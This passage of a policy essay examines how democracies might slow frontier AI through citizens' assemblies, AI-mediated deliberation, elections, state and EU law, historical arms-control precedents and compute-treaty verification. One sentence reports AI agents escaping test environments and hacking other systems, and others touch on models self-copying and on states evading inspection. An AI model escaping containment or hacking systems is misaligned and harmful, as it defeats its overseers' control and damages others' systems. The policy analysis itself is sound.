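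Deliberative polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the 1980s, uses larger samples and measures how opinions change. As the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains, participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of experts and then rate the proposals again. Organisers have done this more than 150 times in 50 countries. Some also survey a control group that does not deliberate. If the participants' average rating rises from 5.0 to 6.2 while the control group's rises from 5.0 to 5.3, deliberation accounts for about 0.9 points of the participants' 1.2-point rise.

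Deliberative polls avoid one weakness of most persuasion experiments because participants hear more than one side. But the polls measure opinions only on the proposals their organisers chose.

### What people have deliberated about

| Deliberation | People | Subject | Organisers and backers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum on generative AI | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Meta and Stanford |
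| National deliberation, October 2025 | 202 across the United States, 52 in Colorado | A Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people | Stanford |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | What AI agents should do for their users | Stanford, with Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI and society | EPFL and the University of Geneva |

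*Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) found that participants in Meta's discussions ended up with a more positive view of AI, especially those who had known little about it. Before the discussions, people who didn't use chatbots were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, but such gaps generally narrowed. Each country had a control group, so the discussions probably caused these changes.

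Participants in the industry-wide forum were happy for AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, to do low-risk tasks. They were wary of using agents in medicine and finance, but became more open to this if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes executives at Cohere and Meta welcoming the results. Companies can easily follow this advice, because an approval button costs little and may attract customers.

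None of these deliberations was mainly about whether, or how quickly, companies should train more powerful models. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* states that the Colorado law does not cover generative AI. People whom Meta asks how a chatbot should behave cannot answer that the next model should wait, so a more favourable view of AI after the discussion does not mean they consent to the race. The companies that pay for these forums have little reason to ask whether they should build more powerful models, or how fast.

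The Swiss assembly came closest to asking whether AI development should slow down. Its members observed that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted limits on the decisions AI systems could make by themselves. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and support for people changing careers. These are sensible aims for a country that trains few frontier models, but they would hardly affect how fast frontier developers move.

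An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would need to know what the companies' unreleased models can do and how reliably the companies control them. Universities and civic groups checked the briefings for the industry-wide forum, but outsiders cannot check a briefing about a model they have never seen. The details of a dangerous ability may also be unsafe to share with 40 members of the public.

Technical complexity is less of an obstacle than it appears. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and later at judging whether officials respected those decisions, but are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. Citizens can decide whether a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe is acceptable without understanding how engineers train a model. But they need to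 know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and experts' estimates differ by more than that.

### From recommendation to law in Ireland and France

Ireland has the best-known record of turning deliberation into law. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended removing the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018.

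These recommendations had a clear route to a decision, because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. But voters sometimes reject what an assembly recommends. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent rejected another of the convention's recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on the family and care that originated in an assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the proposed wording before the vote.

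The proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a less certain route into law. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens worked out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. President Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to put them directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three of the 149, and his government and parliament weakened others. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

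*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, claims that France implemented more than 60 per cent of the convention's proposals. In February 2021, however, the convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The two assessments are compatible if the essay counts diluted measures, such as the flight ban, as implemented.

A decision to slow frontier AI would resemble the French case more than the Irish ones. Ireland could legalise abortion whatever Britain did, and no industry stood to lose billions. France's proposals threatened airlines, carmakers and builders, and France produces only about 1 per cent of the world's emissions. An assembly on AI would face richer companies and a stronger argument about foreign competition.

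The Swiss assembly had no promise like Macron's, and addressed some of its proposals to society at large. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* (2026) describes a report recommending that the British government set up a standing assembly on AI. A permanent body could begin work on a new question without months of preparation. Ministers could still ignore it unless the law required them to reply or put its proposals to a vote.

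### A global assembly on the pace of AI

An assembly in one country cannot reassure the governments of others. Landemore and Tang regard the AI race as one stag hunt inside another, where each side will cooperate only if it trusts the others to do the same. They therefore want a global assembly to serve as a witness that every side can believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang object that the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. A Chinese official has no reason to trust this arrangement. The global assembly would be independent of the companies and of national governments, and its members would reflect the diversity of humanity.

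Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) added a quicker way to begin, intended for the broader question of what AI is for. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft "global constitution" within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft together online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

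The consultation is feasible. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries within a week. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI system should follow, and trained a model on the results. That model gave less biased answers than the standard model in some areas. But when Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it again relied on a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts.

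Landemore admits that a document based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, because they are not representative of humanity. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. That correction took more than a century, so the comparison is not very reassuring if AI is moving as quickly as she fears. The models that summarise people's answers could also distort them. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

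A true lottery would raise a different problem of legitimacy. If the organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and only about 40 American. Many Americans would object to such a body judging their companies. The Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, and the other members would know this.

The assembly would also lack authority. Landemore expects its constitution to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She would have participating countries deny access to shared safety research and favourable chip deals to countries that refuse to join. That might influence a country that struggles to buy chips, but it would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

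Ordinary citizens without power might give governments enough assurance to slow a race, if the main thing missing were an honest account of what inspectors had found. A government might believe a report that a thousand people from every region had examined, even if it would dismiss the same report from its rival. Citizens could vouch for the inspectors' fairness, but they cannot find a hidden data centre, so governments would still need the inspectors and their own intelligence services to detect cheating.

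The last objection is that deliberation takes too long. France's convention took nine months to deal with one subject in one country and one language. The European Union's panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected citizens, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. They show that people can deliberate across languages, but not that they can do so worldwide at short notice. Patel and Wilson reported in March 2025, in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, though it would begin with climate. Rushing is also dangerous, because if an assembly judged the risk to be small on this year's evidence, companies could quote its verdict for years.

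The United Nations would be the obvious convener. Its General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of that dialogue, published recommendations for its next meeting in July 2026. But the two UN bodies exist to assess evidence and build agreement among governments, and neither can order a company to stop training a model.

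### Using AI to widen the discussion

Fishkin argues that three democratic goals conflict: giving everyone an equal say, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. An election achieves the first two but requires no careful thought, while an assembly of 40 people leaves almost everyone out. Several research groups have tried to ease this conflict by using AI to help more people deliberate.

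In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known attempt, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many statements, perhaps 32, that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, the machine revises it, and the members choose between the two versions. The process takes about 15 minutes.

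The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose five people discuss whether developers should need a government licence to train AI models, and the machine predicts these rankings.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Licences for all models | Licences for the largest models | No licences |
| 1 | Licences for the largest models | Licences for all models | No licences |
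| 2 | No licences | Licences for the largest models | Licences for all models |

If only first choices counted, licences for the largest models would come last, with one vote. But in direct contests, that option beats both licences for all models and no licences by three votes to two. The machine uses the Schulze method, which selects an option that wins all its direct contests if one exists, so it tends to find compromises that an ordinary vote would miss.

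In the 2024 experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers got the same results with a representative British sample. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions about their fair weight, and the versions revised after criticism gave them more. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, think a similar system could in principle mediate among very large groups, but they say that much technical and theoretical work remains, including finding ways for participants to verify that the machine has treated them fairly.

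A statement that everyone accepts may also decide nothing. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, encountered this problem when they had AI agents debate on behalf of simulated people. The agents drafted rules for swarms of AI systems and agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A discussion about the pace of AI would need to force similar trade-offs, since almost anyone can endorse "responsible progress" if they don't have to say how long to delay a training run.

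In another test of the agents, 746 real people each took part in one discussion directly, had an agent speak for them in another, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote a policy alone. Most people liked direct participation best. On a scale where the single system scores 0 and direct participation scores 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. But even the direct discussion involved only one human, with four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment does not show how agents compare with a meeting of citizens.

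Such agents might consider confidential information that a company or government would not show to the public. This could help with the secrecy that hampers any assembly on frontier AI, but citizens would have to trust an agent's conclusions without seeing its evidence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents achieved more for the people they represented if those people told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the model, and agents running on Claude had the most. It would be awkward if citizens' influence over AI policy depended on which AI company's model they used.

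These tools do not by themselves make anyone act. The Japanese party Team Mirai has gone furthest in connecting one to a legislature. Citizens describe a problem to its chatbot, which drafts a proposal, and the party's lawmakers may introduce it if enough people support it. The party won eleven seats in Japan's lower house in February 2026. But many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, and it takes no position of its own on divisive issues. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a workshop where participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. Many of the participants build such tools, which makes their pessimism more credible.

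### What votes and laws have changed

Elections force people in power to respond, but a voter cannot use one to send a precise message about AI. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of the United States Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), writes that AI did not seem to decide races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

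The two accounts are compatible, since an issue can dominate a legislature without having decided who was elected to it. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. One industry group, Leading the Future, had launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its defeats may make legislators less afraid of the industry. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, including many Republicans.

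WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which do not need the president's signature. A committee could use them to obtain some of the information about unreleased models that citizens now lack. This would help voters judge whether they want the next model slowed, although it would not itself slow that model.

Voters have the most direct power over data centres, because local governments control the land. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge proposed data centre, Project Blue, after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use. The vote led the developer to choose a design that needed less water, but the developer still pursued the project outside the city's jurisdiction.

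Local refusals of data centres have little effect on the overall pace while other places are willing to host them. A company that needs ten sites and is refused 30 per cent of the time has to apply for about 14 (10 / 0.7). If refusals rose to 80 per cent, it would need 50 applications, and the delays might start to matter, though it could also build abroad. Residents mostly vote on their own water, noise and bills. Amodei, however, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, paying people's higher electricity bills, as he recommends, would not remove the opposition.

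State laws apply to frontier AI more directly. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, had earlier written a bill requiring safety tests, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law that passed mainly requires disclosure, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation are trivial for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

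In September 2026, five sponsors of these laws called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They added that a framework should not replace legislation. But they were among the legislators who had done most to regulate frontier AI, and they were asking its developers to do something their own laws did not require.

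The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers give it influence over what companies sell in Europe and how they test it. They could also slow development if losing European customers made a rushed model unprofitable.

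But the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there for its own research. Its power over testing is also disputed. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law's scope, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the law covers frontier AI least while companies are developing it.

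Much also depends on decisions that no legislature makes. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, points out that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, and that businesses make choices about AI's infrastructure with little public accountability. She credits President Biden's policies with offering a democratic vision of AI, but notes that they created no binding rules to make AI tools accountable to the public. Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly, and President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office.

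### Are democracies too slow?

Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He says that four years ago AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code and now they write most of the leading AI companies' software, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He thinks even the policies governments are now adopting are at least a year behind. The European law is evidence for his view. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

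Legislators were only partly to blame for the delay. Amodei admits that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have demanded useless paperwork and missed the real risks. AI companies also lobbied against some of the laws that would have come sooner.

Democracies can act much faster when an institution already has the power to do so. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the American aviation regulator grounded the model within three days, without needing a legislature to debate its software. The model stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Italy's data protection authority similarly acted against ChatGPT ten days after a leak of users' data in March 2023. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

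In both cases, legislators had done the slow work years earlier. Xiyue similarly suggests that a citizens' assembly decide in advance what officials may do in an AI emergency, and review their conduct afterwards. Officials could then respond within hours without inventing their own mandate. For example, an assembly might decide that a regulator should halt a training run if the model had copied itself outside the company's control, and how long the halt could last without a vote.

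Amodei also wants an agency modelled on the American aviation regulator. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for specified dangers, and the government could block a model's release. This would go considerably further than disclosure, but it applies only to release, so a company could still use a blocked model internally to help build the next one. To control the pace of development, a regulator would also need authority over training, which is closer to what Carlsmith proposes.

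A regulator with that authority could slow every company in its own country, including those that disagreed with the public. The aviation comparison is less helpful between countries. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, because it feared for its own passengers and gained nothing by keeping the aircraft flying. A government that sees a rival pause its frontier models may gain a great deal by continuing to develop its own, and American inspectors have no right to enter Chinese data centres.

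## When rivals have held back, and why

In the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though American inspectors had no right to enter the Soviet Union. If races to develop dangerous technologies generally cannot be stopped, such agreements should be rare and cover only things that nobody much wanted. The historical record partly supports this.

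### The test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union each thought their survival depended on nuclear weapons, and their weapon designers learned something from every test. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September, and tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against testing.

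Scientists then gave parents a reason to care about nuclear testing. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth. From December 1958, a group in St Louis that included the physicians Louise and Eric Reiss collected baby teeth that children had lost. Its first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen through the 1950s. That year, about 50,000 women marched against nuclear weapons in 60 American cities.

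Early results from the Baby Tooth Survey could have influenced President Kennedy when he signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Popular accounts partly credit the survey's most famous finding, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. That finding came too late to influence him, because children born in 1963 had not yet lost any teeth when he signed.

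The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and public concern about the new fallout finally forced negotiations. The obstacle was verification. Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Washington insisted on inspections, while Moscow wanted to agree on a treaty first and discuss checks afterwards. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They then reached an agreement in only 12 days, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

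Both governments had other motives besides fallout. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous October, and declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials also worried about their allies and about the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Public pressure probably had its greatest effect on which tests the treaty banned, since the treaty ended only those that put strontium in milk.

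The three original signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty kept to it, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive material. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all underground. France and China refused to sign, and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty removed a danger to children's health but hardly slowed the arms race.

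### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to make, which was one reason for the United States to give them up. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that developing them would show other countries how. Thousands of scientists petitioned against chemical and biological weapons in 1967. The next year thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise.

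The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It includes no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had no firm proof of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Some of its scientists had mistakenly believed that the Americans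 were cheating too, and the treaty provided for no inspections, so they had no way to find out.

Korzekwa (2023), *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider wrong. It is also the best case on record for the inevitability claim, since a great power signed a promise and broke it on an enormous scale. But the United States did not restart its own programme when it learned the truth. Meselson had argued that Americans were better off without these weapons whatever the Soviets did, so Soviet cheating gave them no reason to change their minds.

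### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs were safe to handle and worth billions of dollars a year. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science for years. American shoppers began buying fewer aerosols before their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

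Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Under much stricter amendments adopted later, rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries, which received extra time and money, did so by 2010. Members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Every country has now joined.

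Outsiders detected cheating on the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years, and air samples showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the reports and a Chinese crackdown.

The protocol is good evidence that scientific argument can overcome a profitable industry, but weaker evidence that rivals will make sacrifices for each other. Every country's emissions added to the damage, so a large country benefited from cutting its own emissions, and American officials estimated that the benefits would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements. A frontier AI company that stops has no comparable product to sell instead, and it may not reduce the danger if its rivals carry on.

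### Editing human embryos

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue human genetic modification even though it could make them more competitive, and that they hold back without any explicit agreement. Changing an embryo's genes could prevent some hereditary diseases, and some parents would presumably pay for taller or cleverer children. A person whose genes were changed this way may pass the change on to their own children.

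Scientists did most of the persuading against heritable gene editing in humans. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier after 2012, and in 2015 several leading biologists called for a halt to using it to start pregnancies. That December, an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies declared this use irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Dozens of countries prohibit this use by law.

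In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him almost immediately. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime. Only three such children are known.

Other gene-edited babies could exist, because no inspector caught He Jiankui. Journalists found his entry in a register of clinical trials, and he published videos about the twins himself. A clinic that avoided publicity might go unnoticed for years. The temptation to edit embryos has also been fairly weak so far, since most couples who carry a hereditary disease can have their embryos screened instead, and intelligence depends on so many genes that nobody knows how to edit for it. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing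 embryos, so the norm against creating gene-edited babies may soon be harder to maintain.

### Giving up alone

Countries have also dropped technologies without any deal. In the 1950s Sweden's military commanders wanted an atomic bomb as protection against the Soviet Union, and the country had the scientists and uranium to build one. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats came out against it in 1956. The party was split, so Tage Erlander, the prime minister, kept postponing the decision. While he did, public opinion turned against the bomb and the armed forces began to worry that it would take money away from aircraft. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It probably also counted on American help in a war, which made going without a bomb less risky.

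Sweden was one of many states that gave up pursuing nuclear weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them.

The United States dropped out of the commercial race to build supersonic airliners in 1971, when Congress stopped funding Boeing's after a campaign against its noise, cost and possible effects on the atmosphere. Supporters had warned that the Anglo-French Concorde and a Soviet rival would take the market. They did, but the market was hardly worth having. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the British and French governments never recovered what they had spent. People who say that China will win the AI race if America slows down are also making a claim about how much winning is worth, and that claim can be wrong.

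### How AI compares

The ratings for AI and the earlier cases below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Strategic value | Commercial value | Who could do it | Would others notice? | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests in the air | High | None | Four countries in 1963 | Almost certainly | Underground tests |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | None | Dozens of countries | Often not | Other weapons |
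| CFCs | None | Billions of dollars a year | A few dozen companies | Yes, after a delay | New refrigerants |
| Edited embryos | Uncertain and distant | Small so far | Many laboratories | Only if somebody talked | Screening embryos |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Possibly trillions of dollars a year | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large data centres, yes; what they compute, no | Existing models, for many uses |

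The best reason to doubt that past successes at restraint will carry over to frontier AI is that none of the earlier technologies combined such great military and commercial value. Maas adds that countries found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when it needed years of work before it earned anything and when a single institution controlled it. AI is already being sold, and several companies are building it.

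It is more encouraging that frontier AI has few capable developers and that they need large buildings. In both respects it resembles nuclear testing more than germ weapons. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a limit on the computing power used for training would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve it. The race could then continue out of sight, as it did after the test ban.

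AI may also leave less room for failure. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Many people admire the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. If one superintelligence would be fatal, an AI treaty with four exceptions would only delay the disaster.

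### Who picks the cases?

The organisation AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. It has investigated three cases in detail. Scientists and environmental groups have largely blocked experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, several countries have restricted nuclear power, and ethics boards have discouraged trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

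Korzekwa reports that cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. But it is unclear who could have collected the money, which he regards as the biggest weakness of the three cases. A vaccine company would not have earned trillions by ending the pandemic a month earlier, so perhaps nobody had an incentive that large. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

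Restraint is easy to overlook because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Historians write far more about arms races and broken treaties than about abandoned proposals, such as Edward Teller's for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more investigation.

Advocates of restraint can err the other way by counting every abandoned project as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to their unmanly image, but their limited range probably mattered more. Both errors can be large. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 50 and drop 50. If records survive for 90 per cent of those they built and 10 per cent of those they dropped, a historian will find 45 built and 5 dropped, and will conclude that governments hold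 back one time in ten, when in fact they dropped half. But if 40 of the 50 dropped technologies were useless or unaffordable, governments showed genuine restraint in only 10 of the 100 cases, which happens to match the historian's figure.

No one knows how often governments restrain valuable technologies, so past cases don't give a probability that they will restrain AI. They do show that governments sometimes restrain valuable technologies. Some of that restraint has been a mistake. Grace says that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

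### Counting chips

A limit on AI would need better checks than the Biological Weapons Convention had. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It limits operations rather than capabilities because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The United States and China would run the system together, each with a veto.

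Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared buildings. They would register the chips, with serial numbers where possible, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Officials could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and look for undeclared buildings by their size and electricity use.

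The size of the smallest group of chips that inspectors must be able to find depends on how long a group would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 in realistic use performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so N chips reach the limit in about 10⁹/N seconds.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Chance of finding them, according to the draft's authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
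| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | May be poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Treaty allows them unmonitored |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in 12 days. The limit is low, so breaking it would not be a disaster in itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as the limit allows to train a model it released in late 2024. A training run a hundred times over the limit would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. But algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the rate the draft cites, then after three years the hidden group could match that larger run in about six weeks.

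For this reason the draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, which is its most intrusive provision. According to the draft, the ban would likely be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions with an old model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to tell the difference.

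Chips could keep a protected log of their own work. Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or meters that measure electricity use, and compare the readings with what the owner has declared. They could also rerun part of a declared job on computers they trust. If the result differs, or if the declared jobs account for only 70 per cent of the electricity, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy. The other three methods depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying.

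Baker and colleagues think that each method, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that together the methods would cover one another's weaknesses. If six methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). But a secret site could defeat several methods at once, because inspectors cannot meter a building they have not found.

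The technical methods are mostly unproven. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade those that rely on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. The draft treaty cites an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to deceive the inspectors.

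Whistleblower schemes could start much sooner. If 500 people work on a secret project and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 92 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). The real chance can be far lower. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed far more people but had no senior defector for about 15 years, because the state chose its staff carefully, watched them and could punish their families. A democracy would find such secrecy harder to maintain, so relying on whistleblowers might favour dictatorships.

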